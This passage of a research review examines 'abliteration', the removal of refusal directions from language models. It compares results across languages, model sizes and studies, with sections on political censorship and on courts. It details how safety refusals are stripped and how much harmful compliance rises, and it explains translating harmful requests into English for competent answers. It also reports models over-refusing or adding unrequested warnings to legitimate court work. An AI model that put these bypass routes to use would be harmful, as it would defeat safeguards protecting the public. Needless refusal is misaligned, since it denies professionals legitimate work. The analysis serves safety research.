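gustipardo suggests that removal works best when the languages' refusal directions are most alike. If the directions diverge, removing the English one should mainly affect English. The middle model fits this explanation, with both the highest mean cosine similarity and the highest compliance.

The other two models do not fit this explanation. The largest has the lowest similarity, at 0.27, yet its compliance after the edit was 21.5 points higher than the smallest model's. The post's discussion mistakenly attributes the lowest similarity to the smallest model, which makes the explanation look better supported than it is.

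In the smallest model, compliance did not exceed 47% in any language, including English, the language used to find the refusal direction. A lack of similarity between languages cannot explain why so much refusal remained in English, so the edit must have been incomplete even there. The other languages did not lag far behind, since gains in this model ranged only from 34 to 41 points.

The cosine similarities are also too low to explain the transfer that did occur. When two directions have a similarity of 0.37, removing one leaves 93% of the other's length, yet compliance in the middle model rose by at least 55 points in every language. Each mean also covers 21 language pairs, but only the six that include English matter for an edit based on English.

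The cosines may be inaccurate, because gustipardo estimated each direction from 100 harmful prompts and only ten harmless ones. The variance of the random error in a difference of averages is proportional to

1/n(harmful) + 1/n(harmless)

This is 0.11 here and about 0.016 in the 2025 experiment, which used 128 prompts of each kind. If the prompts vary equally, the random part of the vector is about 2.7 times as long here. Random errors that differ between languages push the cosines towards zero. But if the ten harmless prompts were the same in every language, their peculiarities would make the directions look more alike. It is hard to tell which effect was larger, and the differences of 0.04 to 0.10 between model sizes are too small to support much of an explanation.

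Low similarity between English and Hindi is not a general feature of multilingual models. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* found a similarity of 0.90 between the two languages in Sarvam-30B, using 100 matched pairs of prompts per language. The comparison is loose, though, because the paper measured this for a harm direction, which was almost at right angles to the model's refusal direction.

### A different model or a weaker edit

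Compliance did not exceed 74% in any language for any of the modified Gemma 4 models, whereas the rates in the 2025 experiment approached or passed 90%. gustipardo suggests that refusal in Gemma 4 may depend less on a single direction, or that the public script may remove the direction less thoroughly than the 2025 procedure did.

Part of the gap may come from the scoring. The 2025 study counted every answer that was not a refusal as compliance, while the Gemma 4 test excluded partial answers. The choice of judge could also matter. In *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, two judges agreed on 96.2% of refusal labels but barely agreed on which answers were harmful (a kappa of 0.15, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Deciding whether an answer complies fully or only partly may be closer to judging harm than to identifying a refusal.

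*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) provides the most useful scholarly evidence. It applied the same four kinds of edit to older and newer models and tested them on 972 harmful prompts, using WildGuard, the judge from the 2025 study. It did not compare languages. The table gives the percentage of prompts that two Gemma models refused.

| Edit | Gemma 2 27B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
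| None | 88.3 | 89.3 |
| One direction | 73.8 | 90.1 |
| One direction, adjusted to limit side effects | 45.2 | 40.4 |
| Several directions | 65.2 | 67.8 |
| Optimised weight changes, no direction | 26.6 | 0.6 |

The same Gemma 4 model refused 90.1% of the prompts after one edit and 0.6% after another. The refusals that remained in gustipardo's test are therefore poor evidence that refusal is hard to remove from the model. Gemma 4 was also not consistently harder to edit than Gemma 2.

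The Gemma 2 column can be compared with earlier work by Wang and colleagues, who removed nearly all refusals from a smaller Gemma 2 model by changing its activations while it ran. Young's edits instead changed the weights, as the published Gemma 4 edits do. The two methods are usually equivalent, but not in Gemma 2 and Gemma 4, which rescale each part's output before adding it to the residual stream, so some of the removed direction can return. When Young corrected one edit for this, Gemma 4's refusal rate fell from 40.4% to about 20%, but its average score on five ability tests dropped by 21.4 points.

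Young's edits also understate how far refusals can be reduced, because they were made with a fixed search budget and a limit on side effects. Other people had published eight modified versions of five models, including Gemma 4 31B, and these refused 6.4% of the prompts on average. Four of the eight refused less often than Young's best version of the same model.

This evidence suggests that the weaker edit is the main reason for the gap, at least for the largest model. Gemma 4 may still represent refusal differently, since the edit that left only 0.6% did not rely on a direction. There is no comparable test for the two smaller models.

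gustipardo proposes applying another method, such as the 2025 procedure, to the same models. To isolate the effect of the edit, researchers would need to keep the prompts and languages the same and score all the answers with both judges. If compliance in Gemma 4 then rose to about 90%, the published edit was weak. If it stayed near 70%, the difference would lie in the model. Applying the public script to the Gemma 2 model from the 2025 experiment would provide a check from the other side, because a weak edit should fall well short of 90% there too.

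### Model size

In this test, the smallest Gemma 4 model kept the most refusals, which contradicts the idea that safeguards are easier to remove from smaller models. But the test used only one edited copy of each model, so it can't show that size caused the difference. When Young repeated ten edits on two small Qwen models with a different random starting point, refusal rates changed by a median of 9.4 points and by as much as 25.2. The largest change matches the gap between the smallest and middle Gemma models. Results from the public script may vary less than those from Young's methods, but finding out would require testing several edited copies of each size.

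Other studies also find no consistent effect of size. *Not All Refusals Are Equal* (Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin, 2026) applied a partial edit aimed at cybersecurity requests to 24 models. Refusal fell by 38.9 points in an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model but by only 1.4 in a related 14-billion-parameter model. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) found that, among 20 published modified models, some with 14 billion parameters complied as often as others with 70 billion. The larger of the two modified Llama models that Krasnodębska and colleagues tested did give more harmful answers, but that comparison was too uneven to show much about the effect of size.

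## What changes and what stays when refusals disappear

A compliance rate measures how often an edited model answers, but not the content or quality of its answers. Several studies from 2026 examined the answers and found that removing the refusal direction leaves much of a model's training intact. An edited Qwen model began to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown but kept affirming Beijing's position on Taiwan. A Llama model edited for court work stopped refusing but still added content warnings. The edit also adds no knowledge or language skill, so it can make few useful answers available in a language the model handles badly.

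### Taiwan and Tiananmen in three scripts

Some people choose edited models because they expect that a model that no longer refuses will also be free of political censorship. *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (Ko, 2026), by a member of Taiwan's parliament, tested this expectation on Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and on Nemotron 3.5 Bolt, from the US company NVIDIA. Ko compared each model with an abliterated copy that someone else had published. The copies had a clearer baseline than the modified 8B Llama model in the European study, because each copy differed from its original only in the parts of the network that its editors had declared.

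Ko asked the same questions in English, in Traditional Chinese characters (used in Taiwan and Hong Kong), and in Simplified characters (used in mainland China). A program converted the Traditional text to Simplified one character at a time, so the two Chinese versions had the same wording.

The main test used 22 pairs of opposing statements, and the models had to answer yes or no to each statement. Sixteen pairs concerned the status of Taiwan, officially the Republic of China (ROC). In each of these, one statement matched the ROC constitution and how Taiwan is actually governed, and the other matched the position of the People's Republic of China (PRC). One pair, for example, consisted of a statement that the PRC has no jurisdiction over Taiwan and a statement that Taiwan is PRC territory. Three more pairs concerned 1989, and three control pairs made similar claims about Japan, New Zealand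 and South Korea.

Ko estimated the probability of a yes to each statement and subtracted:

d = P(yes to the ROC statement) − P(yes to the PRC statement)

Index S is the average of *d* over the pairs. It is +1 if the model always affirms the ROC side and rejects the PRC side, −1 if it does the reverse, and 0 if it favours neither. The subtraction matters because an edit might simply make a model more agreeable. If the two probabilities rise from 0.6 and 0.2 to 0.7 and 0.3, *d* stays at 0.4.

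The table gives Index S for the 16 pairs on Taiwan's status.

| Model | Traditional | Simplified | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bolt, original | +0.58 | +0.05 | +0.57 |
| Bolt, edited | +0.61 | +0.11 | +0.62 |
| Qwen, original | −0.07 | −0.36 | −0.15 |
| Qwen, edited | +0.20 | −0.15 | +0.20 |

The edit changed what Qwen would discuss. The original refused to answer open questions about 1989 in 23 of 27 attempts and gave the official account in the other four. The edited copy never refused. It also distinguished the statement that the army had fired on civilians from its denial, which the original had not done in any script. Removing the refusal direction ended political refusals too, even though editors usually compute it from requests about crime and other harms. Ko suggests that the developers may have trained the two kinds of refusal together.

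The edited Qwen still affirmed that Taiwan is part of the PRC, with a probability of 0.77 in Traditional characters, 0.98 in Simplified and 0.80 in English. The original called Taiwan an "inalienable" or "integral" part of China in 166 of 243 open answers, and the edited copy did so in 115. The edited copy also kept some of the official vocabulary for 1989, such as "political turmoil", and used it as its own description.

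These answers depend partly on the name used for Taiwan. When Ko replaced "Taiwan" with "the Republic of China (Taiwan)", the edited Qwen's probability of affirming that Taiwan is part of the PRC fell to 0.33 in Traditional characters and 0.09 in English, but stayed at 0.80 in Simplified. The model still hardly ever affirmed that the ROC is a sovereign state. Its answers therefore still reflected Beijing's position after the edit, but less uniformly than the results for "Taiwan" alone suggest.

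In Bolt, the script affected the answers far more than the edit did. The original model's probability of affirming that Taiwan is part of the PRC was 0.91 in Simplified characters and 0.06 in Traditional ones. Its index differed by 0.53 between the two scripts, while the edit changed it by at most 0.06. Both models scored above 0.9 on the control pairs in every script, so they can evidently process Simplified text well enough. The difference between scripts likely comes from the text the models learned from. In a sample of 740,000 Chinese web pages, those mentioning Taiwan used the PRC's political terms 3.7 times as often in Simplified characters as in Traditional ones. If the models learned their answers from such text, removing a refusal direction would not undo that learning.

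Ko's conclusion that the script has a larger effect than the edit in both models is too strong. In the original Qwen, the gap between the scripts was 0.29, and the edit raised the index by 0.21 to 0.34, so the two effects were similar in size. Bolt is also a weak test of what removal does, because the original refused only once in 243 open answers.

The edit made Bolt readier to answer yes. In Traditional characters, the probability that it would call Taiwan a country rose from 0.22 to 0.51, while the probability that it would call Taiwan part of the PRC rose from 0.42 to 0.60 in one phrasing. The paired statements showed that the model had become more agreeable, rather than revealing the hidden pro-Beijing leaning that Ko had suspected after seeing the second answer flip from no to yes in a pilot. Asked in Chinese whether they supported Taiwanese independence, the original and edited models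 both mostly evaded the question by replying that they were language models trained by NVIDIA researchers.

Ko holds that the ROC is a state and not part of the PRC, and positive scores on the index mean agreement with that position. Readers who disagree can still compare the original and edited models, since both were tested on the same statements. The study's technical limits are more serious. It covers only two model families, both heavily compressed, and the index uses so few pairs that the true value behind the edited Qwen's −0.15 in Simplified characters could be zero. Some of the edited Qwen's weights were also stored at higher precision than the original's, which may explain part of its shift.

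A four-sentence instruction changed the edited Qwen's answers more than the edit itself had. Ko told the model that it was assisting a user in Taiwan and that the ROC is a sovereign state, and the index rose to between 0.93 and 0.97 in all three scripts. The instruction supplied many of the answers, so the result shows how readily the model follows context rather than how it would answer unprompted. An instruction with the opposite content might work just as well, but Ko did not try one.

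### Translation and summaries in criminal courts

Some professionals also have good reasons to want fewer refusals. The Swiss Federal Supreme Court works in German, French and Italian, and its staff use language models on the court's own computers to draft translations and short summaries. They know the languages and can check the drafts. But criminal cases contain detailed accounts of violence and sexual abuse, and models sometimes refuse to process these accounts, or they add warnings. A warning that a passage is horrific is distracting and can look like an attempt to influence how the court sees the case.

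In *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts*, Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues (2026) measured the problem with the 100 most severe of 648 candidate passages from the court's published rulings. Because of this selection, their rates do not represent the court's everyday work. They prepared each passage in German, French, Italian and English, and asked five open-weight models to translate or summarise it. Three language models judged the answers by majority vote.

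The five models behaved differently. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B refused 14.7% of the summaries and 7.0% of the translations, and Llama 3.3 70B refused about 7% of each. Llama refused 13.6% of translations into French but only 1.9% of those into German. Gemma 4 31B almost never refused but added a warning to 26.5% of its translations. Qwen3 32B neither refused nor added a warning. Counting only refusals in English would have missed the warnings and the differences between languages.

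Some models also completed the task but left out or softened the explicit details. For a court, this may be worse than a refusal, because the reader can see a refusal but may not notice that a summary omits a crucial part of the offence.

Wuhrmann and colleagues then removed the refusal direction from Llama 3.3 70B. The table shows the results in percent.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
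| Refusals of court tasks | 6.8 | 0 |
| Court tasks with an added warning | 7.9 | 5.1 |
| Summaries judged sanitised | 12.3 | 3.7 |
| Score on MMLU | 81.3 | 80.6 |
| Score on TruthfulQA | 71.5 | 64.4 |
| Attack success on HarmBench | 14.5 | 55.5 |

The edit ended the refusals in all four languages, and translation quality fell by less than 0.1 on a five-point scale. Most of the warnings remained, which suggests that they depend only partly on the refusal direction.

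The fall in sanitised summaries is potentially the most valuable result for a court, but it is among the least certain. The three judges often disagreed about what counted as sanitised, so the reported figures come from one judge. Omissions are also hard to interpret, because every summary leaves something out and the two versions of the model wrote summaries of different lengths. But when the researchers read some of the summaries themselves, they found that the original model had omitted important details of offences that the edited model kept.

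The edit raised the share of successful attacks on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, from 14.5% to 55.5%. A different modified version of the same model, available for anyone to download, reached 82.5%. The edit removes refusals both for a clerk summarising an assault and for someone planning one. Wuhrmann and colleagues describe the increase in successful attacks as tunable, since the two versions differ so much. However, they did not test the downloadable version on the court tasks, so it is unclear how much harm a milder edit could avoid while still helping the court.

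The benefit was measured in four languages, but the harm was measured only in English, the language of HarmBench. The transfer found in earlier experiments makes a similar increase in harmful compliance likely in German, French and Italian. The risk for the court is limited because its own staff use the model behind access controls. The researchers did not publish the edited weights. Publishing such a model to help courts would make the same compliance available to everyone else.

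A court could try less drastic remedies first. It could switch to Qwen3, which had a clean record, if that model's translations are good enough. Repeating a request may also help, because refusals and warnings are partly random. Of the requests that drew a refusal or warning at least once in three attempts, about two-thirds also got a normal answer at least once.

Explaining the context to the model is less dependable. In the Swiss study, a one-sentence instruction identifying the court halved Llama 3.3 70B's refusals. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite effect in some smaller models. The study tested 1,652 paragraphs from 200 of the same court's judgments in English, French and German, with and without a statement that the user was legal counsel at a national supreme court. With the statement, Llama 3.1 8B's refusal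 rate rose from 18.8% to 69.0% in English, from 12.5% to 23.4% in French and from 25.6% to 28.5% in German. The small Swiss model Apertus refused 19.3% of the French paragraphs, up from 1.1%, but less than 4% of the English and German ones. Small Qwen and Gemma models refused almost nothing with or without the statement.

The two studies used different models, tasks and wording, so their results do not directly contradict each other. A professional who honestly explains why they need help may be more likely to be refused, and the size of the effect depends on the language. This strengthens the case for reducing refusals in professional work, though better training could reduce them without also making models comply with harmful requests.

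### Willingness and skill

An edited model can help with a harmful request only if it answers and has the ability to answer well. Removing the refusal direction mainly affects whether it answers. In *Behind Harmful Compliance*, Kabir and Tiganj (2026) found that two edited models kept nearly all their general ability and, when asked directly, still classified many harmful requests as policy violations.

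*Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) compared the scores of six models with 8 to 32 billion parameters on 1,000 MMLU questions before and after removing the refusal direction. Scores changed by at most 2.1 points, and four of the six models scored slightly higher after the edit. This shows that the edit does little damage to factual knowledge, but MMLU is a multiple-choice exam and a poor test of whether a model can carry out a long task.

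In *Willing but Unable*, Carleo, Liguori and colleagues (2026) asked programming models of three sizes to introduce a known security weakness into safe code, to produce examples for training programs that detect such weaknesses. The largest model refused every request until its refusal direction was removed, after which it stopped refusing and usually succeeded. The smallest rarely refused even before the removal, and it failed more often than it succeeded both before and after. In some of these failures, it complied but only repeated the original code with an added comment.

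The study covered one model family and one kind of weakness, and used human reviewers to confirm the successes. Its result fits the general view that removing the refusal direction exposes skills a model already has but does not add new ones. The same should hold across languages, although Carleo and colleagues did not compare any.

Let *c* be the share of harmful requests that a model answers and *k* the share of those answers that are competent. The share of requests that receive competent help is then

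h = c × k

Removing the refusal direction raises *c* and leaves *k* roughly unchanged. In Ivanova's experiment, removing the English direction raised *c* from 0.049 to 0.998 in English and from 0.879 to 0.977 in Bashkir. Nobody measured *k*, but if it were 0.8 in English and 0.2 in Bashkir, competent help would rise from 4% to 80% of requests in English and only from 18% to 20% in Bashkir. The compliance rates after removal are almost the same in both languages, but the English answers would be four times as likely to be useful.

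There is good evidence that *k* is often low in languages with little training text. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*, Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) tested six unmodified models on 400 harmful requests in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, a creole that mixes English with local languages. More than half of the requests were new and concerned Nigerian politics, ethnic groups or everyday conditions. Two native speakers per language rated whether each answer was harmful, whether it was helpful and whether the model had understood the request, which a single compliance rate does not separate.

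The models refused up to 69% of the requests in English but as little as 0% in Yoruba, largely because they did not understand the Yoruba requests. Even Aya 101, which was trained on 101 languages including Yoruba, understood only 28% of them, so training a model on a language evidently does not guarantee that it can use that language well.

*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* supports the same conclusion. In four small and medium-sized models, the average rate of harmful answers was 64.3% in English and 52.7% across four lower-resource languages. Genuine refusals made up a smaller share of the harmless answers in those languages than in English, so the lower rate was not due to greater caution.

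A model can still be unsafe in a language it understands poorly. Most of the models that Anyanwu and colleagues tested gave more harmful answers in the Nigerian languages than in English, with the largest increase for GPT-4o Mini in Yoruba. A model can understand Yoruba well enough to cause harm but refuse too rarely, which leaves people who use it in Yoruba less protected than English speakers. Wrong answers can also cause harm, for example by giving dangerous advice to someone who trusts them.

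The low-resource language matters much less for someone who deliberately seeks harmful help. Once the English refusal direction is gone, that person can translate the request into English, get the model's best answer and translate it back. In the example above, even if translation spoiled a quarter of the competent English answers, 60% of the requests would still yield competent help, three times the share for requests made directly in Bashkir.

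Translation is also easy to get. An edited model can translate harmful text, and ordinary translation services often accept it. Ivanova used Google's service to translate the harmful test prompts into Bashkir and Tajik. Many safety-trained language models would not translate the court passages, however, so Wuhrmann and colleagues had to use one with weak safeguards. Someone who can use an edited model or a translation service gains little when refusals in Bashkir and Tajik disappear too.

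The exception is harm that depends on the language itself, such as abuse or propaganda aimed at local readers. A translated English draft may sound foreign or miss the references that would make it persuasive. Nigerian Pidgin may be a greater concern than Yoruba because it is close enough to English that models write it better. In Pidgin, the attack success rate was 0.44 for requests involving cultural stereotypes and discrimination, the category that Anyanwu and colleagues found hardest for the models to detect. They tested only unmodified models, so it is still unknown how much removing the refusal direction would add to this kind of harm.

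## One refusal direction or several

Removing the refusal direction ended political refusals in the Qwen model that Ko tested, but left most content warnings in place in the Llama model edited for the Swiss court. These different results raise the question of whether refusal occupies a single direction.

People who describe refusal as fragile often treat three claims as one: that a model represents refusal in one direction, that removing one direction is enough to stop the model refusing, and that refusal would be safer if it were spread over more directions. Each claim can be true or false without the others, and the evidence for them differs a good deal.

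### Cones of refusal directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for further refusal directions in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models by searching rather than by subtracting averages. Adding a direction had to make the model refuse harmless requests, and ablating it had to make the model answer harmful requests without changing its answers to harmless ones. Many directions met both conditions, and they lay together in what the researchers call a concept cone.

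To define a cone, take *N* directions of length 1, all at right angles to one another, and call them b₁ to b₍N₎. The cone contains every combination

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ₍N₎b₍N₎

in which no λ is negative and at least one is above zero. In two dimensions, with b₁ = (1, 0) and b₂ = (0, 1), the cone is the quarter of the plane where neither coordinate is negative. The direction (0.6, 0.8) lies inside it and (0.8, −0.6) lies outside.

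Suppose a model refuses whenever the two coordinates of an activation add up to more than 6, and a harmful request produces the activation (5, 5). The table shows the effect of ablating different directions.

| Direction ablated | In the cone? | Activation left | Sum | Does the model refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | Yes | (0, 5) | 5 | No |
| (0, 1) | Yes | (5, 0) | 5 | No |
| (0.6, 0.8) | Yes | (0.8, −0.6) | 0.2 | No |
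| (0.8, −0.6) | No | (4.2, 5.6) | 9.8 | Yes |

Ablating any of the infinitely many directions in this cone stops the refusal, but refusal in the imaginary model depends on only one quantity, the sum. A cone therefore does not by itself show that a model has several mechanisms for refusing.

Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested. They checked each cone by ablating 256 randomly drawn directions from it, one at a time. In cones with more dimensions, more of these directions had only a weak effect, so it is only approximately true that every direction in a cone controls refusal. Larger Qwen models supported cones with more dimensions. The researchers suggest that this is because the larger models' activations contain more numbers (5,120 in the 14-billion-parameter model and 1,536 in the 1.5-billion one), which leaves more room for separate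 directions.

### Right angles and independence

The directions that span a cone are at right angles, but they can still affect each other across layers. If *v* and *r* are at right angles, ablating *v* at one point in the network leaves the activation's component along *r* unchanged at that point. Later layers compute new values from the altered activation, and the component along *r* can change there.

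For example, suppose an activation has a component of 4 along *v* and 2 along *r*, and a later layer adds half of the *v* component to the *r* component. The *r* component normally rises to 4. Ablating *v* first leaves it at 2, half its normal value, even though the two directions are at right angles.

In the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, Wollschläger and colleagues found a refusal direction at right angles to the usual difference of averages, but ablating either one weakened the other in later layers. They therefore proposed a stricter standard, representational independence, which requires that ablating either direction leave the cosine similarity between the model's activations and the other direction unchanged at every layer.

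Several directions met this standard and still controlled refusal better than random ones, though each new direction was less effective than the last. In the small Gemma model, attack success rose with each direction added to the ablation. Ablating four or more worked better than ablating the difference of averages alone, although the gains then shrank. Combining several differences of averages brought no such gain.

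This is better evidence of several refusal signals than the cones are. It is less clear that the signals are "multiple distinct mechanisms", as the paper puts it. Two signals can have no effect on each other and still contribute to the same decision, as the two coordinates did in the sum example. All the searches also used the same target answers, which the researchers acknowledge may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

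### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also refuse requests for reasons unrelated to safety. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and an early 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Six kinds concern safety and content policy, including crime, hate speech and unqualified professional advice. Two concern the model's limits, as when a user asks for a drawing or treats the model as a person. Two concern requests that are too incomplete or indeterminate to answer, and one is the mistaken refusal of harmless prompts.

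In Gemma, the directions for different kinds of refusal differed widely. The directions for crime and hate speech had a cosine similarity of 0.92, but those for general safety and incomplete requests had a similarity of only 0.13, and typical pairs fell between 0.4 and 0.6. Chance does not explain these differences, because new samples of prompts from the same kind of refusal gave directions with similarities of about 0.95 or more. The topic and wording of the prompts may explain part of the differences.

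When Joad and colleagues added the directions, the differences nearly disappeared. They chose test prompts so that each model normally refused half of the harmful ones and half of the harmless ones. When added strongly enough, each of the 11 directions made Gemma refuse at least 92% of both. The researchers compare this to a single control knob.

The comparison slightly overstates how similar the directions are, because rates this close to 100% have little room to differ. At a lower strength, Gemma refused between 38% and 82% of the harmless prompts, depending on the direction. The one clear exception was the direction for incomplete requests, which left Qwen's refusal rates at about 50%, where they had started.

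The directions did change how the models refused. Asked how to steal money from an old lady, a model steered along the direction for human-like questions replied that it was an AI and incapable of stealing. With the direction for incomplete requests, it replied that it could not understand the question. With the safety directions, it called theft illegal or immoral. This pattern was strongest in Gemma, which cited its own limits in every refusal when steered along the human-like direction. Llama and Qwen, steered the same way, still cited safety most often.

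Removing a single safety direction, by contrast, reduced safety refusals more than other refusals. After Joad and colleagues ablated this direction in Gemma, the model refused between 0% and 15% of the safety-related prompts that it had previously refused. It still refused 34% of the incomplete requests and 45% of the other three kinds unrelated to safety. Much of this remaining refusal is desirable, since a model that can only produce text should refuse requests for drawings with or without its safeguards.

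Directions computed from one kind of refusal were often poor at removing refusals in general. In Gemma, 10 of the 11 directions removed 4% or less of the refusals in a mixed test, and the other, for crime, removed 14%. In Qwen, the share removed ranged from about 1% to more than 70%.

Joad and colleagues report that a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds did much better, removing 70% to 87% of refusals depending on the model. In their appendix, which tests other selections of prompts, those figures match the best results, and the evenly mixed directions averaged only 27% to 46%. Even these lower figures suggest a shared component in Gemma, where the mixed directions did far better than the separate ones. In Llama, the mixed directions did no better than the best separate ones.

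### Why adding and removing differ

Eleven directions can have similar effects when added but different effects when removed if each combines a shared refusal component with a component specific to one kind of refusal. Write an activation as (*u*, *s*), where *u* is its coordinate along the shared component and *s* is its coordinate along a specific component at right angles to it. Suppose the model refuses when *u* is above 3.

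For example, the direction (0.6, 0.8) is mostly specific. Adding ten units of it to a harmless request at (0, 0) gives (6, 8). The model refuses because *u* is 6, and the large value of *s* affects the wording. A harmful request at (8, 0) has a component of 4.8 along the direction, and ablation leaves (5.12, −3.84). The model still refuses because *u* is well above 3.

If *c* is the cosine similarity between the chosen direction and *u*, ablation removes a share c² of the component along *u*, which is 36% here. A direction closer to *u*, (0.96, 0.28), would remove 92% of that component and reduce it to about 0.6, which ends the refusal. Addition has no such limit, because adding more of a direction can make up for a small overlap with *u*.

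Joad and colleagues found signs of a shared component with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation *x* as a much longer list *h*, in which most entries are zero, and then rebuilds the activation from that list:

h = max(0, W x + b)

x̂ = V h + b′

Training adjusts *W*, *V* and the two offsets so that x̂ is close to *x* while few entries of *h* are active. Each entry is a feature whose direction is a column of *V*. Single features are meant to correspond to recognisable ideas more often than single numbers in the activation do. In practice, the labels given to features are imprecise. A language model labelled one of Joad and colleagues' features "malware and doxxing requests" when given crime prompts, but described the same feature as translating attached media when given requests that the model could not fulfil.

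The researchers ranked 16,384 features by how much more often they were active for refused prompts than for answered ones. Of the top 1,000 for each kind of refusal, between 878 and 893 appeared in all 11 lists. The overlap may be inflated, since a list of 1,000 could include many features that hardly respond to any of the prompts. In a more convincing steering test, directions built from just ten features per kind of refusal made Gemma refuse 71% to 100% of harmful prompts, while randomly chosen features had a much weaker effect.

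### Safety features and language features

The shared component matters for multilingual safety only if models also use it in other languages. Upadhyaya and Sikdar studied the same Llama, Qwen and Gemma models as the 2025 experiment, with prompts in English, Chinese, German, Arabic, Vietnamese, Indonesian, Russian and Hindi. For each language and layer, they selected the five features that best predicted a harmful answer, the five that best predicted a harmless one and the five that best identified the language. They compared the directions of these features.

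In the last third of the layers, harm features had an average cosine similarity to language features of 0.30 in Llama and 0.34 in Qwen. In Gemma, the figures for individual languages were only 0.08 to 0.13. At a similarity of 0.5, moving an activation one unit along a harm feature also moves it half a unit along a language feature. An edit meant to change safety may therefore also change the output language.

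Suppressing the harm features in Hindi reduced harmful answers in all three models. In Llama and Qwen, where the similarity between the harm features and the Hindi features was above 0.5, it also made answers drift out of Hindi, and only 76% and 79% of answers, respectively, remained fully fluent. In Gemma, where the similarity was 0.04, the answers stayed in Hindi and 95% were fluent.

In another test, the researchers suppressed the Vietnamese features that predicted harmless answers and replaced the Vietnamese harm features with Chinese ones. The damage was again greater when the features were more similar.

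| Measure | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of Vietnamese and Chinese features | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.81 |
| Fall in the share of lines in Vietnamese (percentage points) | 0.4 | 5.1 | 61.3 |
| Fully fluent answers afterwards (%) | 98 | 90 | 64 |

With three models per test, this relationship is no more than plausible, but it still qualifies the idea that refusal is universal. Upadhyaya and Sikdar's results suggest that models can respond to removal in much the same way across languages, as they did in the 2025 experiment, while organising safety quite differently internally. English stands out most. Near the output, the similarity between its safety features and those of other languages was at most 0.09 in Llama, 0.10 in Gemma and 0.25 in Qwen.

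Removing an English direction worked in German and Thai in all three models, including the two that mix safety with language, so refusal in each language probably does not depend only on these late features. Llama and Gemma share features across languages most in their middle layers, so removal may act on a common signal before it separates by language. Five features at one layer are a small part of what a model computes, and Upadhyaya and Sikdar changed individual features, mostly to make answers safer, without ablating the refusal direction. Their experiments therefore do not contradict the behavioural result.

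The overlap between safety and language features might help explain why the modified 8-billion-parameter Llama model in the European study sometimes switched languages, though its other training could also be the cause.

### Is refusal represented in one direction?

In general, one direction is not enough to control refusal reliably. In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026; not the team behind the 2025 experiment) asked how many directions it takes to control a behaviour reliably. They looked for the smallest number for which adding the directions produces the behaviour, removing them stops it, and further directions make little difference.

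One direction was enough to control refusals that come from safety training in both of the models they tested, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 3B. They also instructed the models to refuse everything, including harmless requests such as a comparison of nuclear fission and fusion. Five directions were not enough to control these instructed refusals. Removing all five had little effect in Llama and made Qwen's answers incoherent. Removing the safety direction also did little to stop the instructed refusals. Similarly, Joad and colleagues' models could still decline impossible tasks without the safety direction.

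Even for safety refusals, a direction that controls refusal may not be the only one that does. Wang, Miehling and colleagues computed Qwen's refusal direction in three ways and got different directions that worked about equally well, as one would expect if refusal directions form a cone.

Recognising harm also seems to be separate from refusing. *Minionese* (2026), a study of multilingual safety, describes work by Zhao and colleagues that found one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal. A model could still represent a request as harmful after an attack stops it from refusing. This fits Kabir and Tiganj's finding that edited models still classify many harmful requests as policy violations.

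Mistaken refusals appear to be more complicated than justified ones. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) found that accounting for 80% of the variation in activations took substantially more dimensions when models refused harmless requests than when they refused harmful ones. Joad and colleagues found that the directions for mistaken and justified refusals were nearly at right angles, with a similarity of about 0.10. Removing the usual direction did help in the Swiss experiment, though these findings might suggest that it would not help a court whose model refuses legitimate work.

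*Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) calls the single-direction account contested and cites other work that locates safety in a small band of middle layers or in roughly 5% of the neurons. These accounts and those based on directions could all be partial descriptions of the same mechanism.

### Is removing one direction enough?

Removing one direction is often enough to stop refusals, even when a model has several refusal directions. In the example with the sum, ablating any direction in the cone stopped the refusal. For real models, the results from the 13 that Arditi and colleagues tested and from the safety-aligned languages in the 2025 experiment are strong evidence that removing one well-chosen direction can be enough to stop safety refusals.

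Removing one refusal direction is not always enough. In *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, Winninger (2026) found that it left most refusals in place in larger reasoning models, and that removing several directions reduced refusals further.

Most of Joad and colleagues' separate directions had almost no effect when ablated in Gemma 2 9B, but Wang and colleagues had already removed nearly all refusals from the same model with one direction in 2025. The failures were therefore due at least as much to the choice of direction as to the model.

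### Would more directions be safer?

How a model combines its refusal directions matters more than how many it has. Suppose a model has two refusal signals, each along its own direction and each at 5 for a harmful request, and a signal counts as strong above 3. If the model refuses only when both signals are strong, removing either one stops the refusal, so the second signal only gives an attacker another way to stop it. If the model refuses when either signal is strong, an attacker would have to remove both.

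Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, offers the best evidence that a wider spread can help. Labunets notes that refusals in training data tend to open with the same words, such as "I'm sorry". Each training example pushes the model's activation towards its opening word, so a repeated opening pushes many activations the same way. This could explain why refusals on many different topics end up concentrated in few directions.

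Labunets measures the concentration with the stable rank, which indicates roughly how many directions a set of vectors makes substantial use of. If σ₁ is the size of the set along its strongest direction and σ₂, σ₃ and so on are the sizes along the others, then

stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + …) / σ₁²

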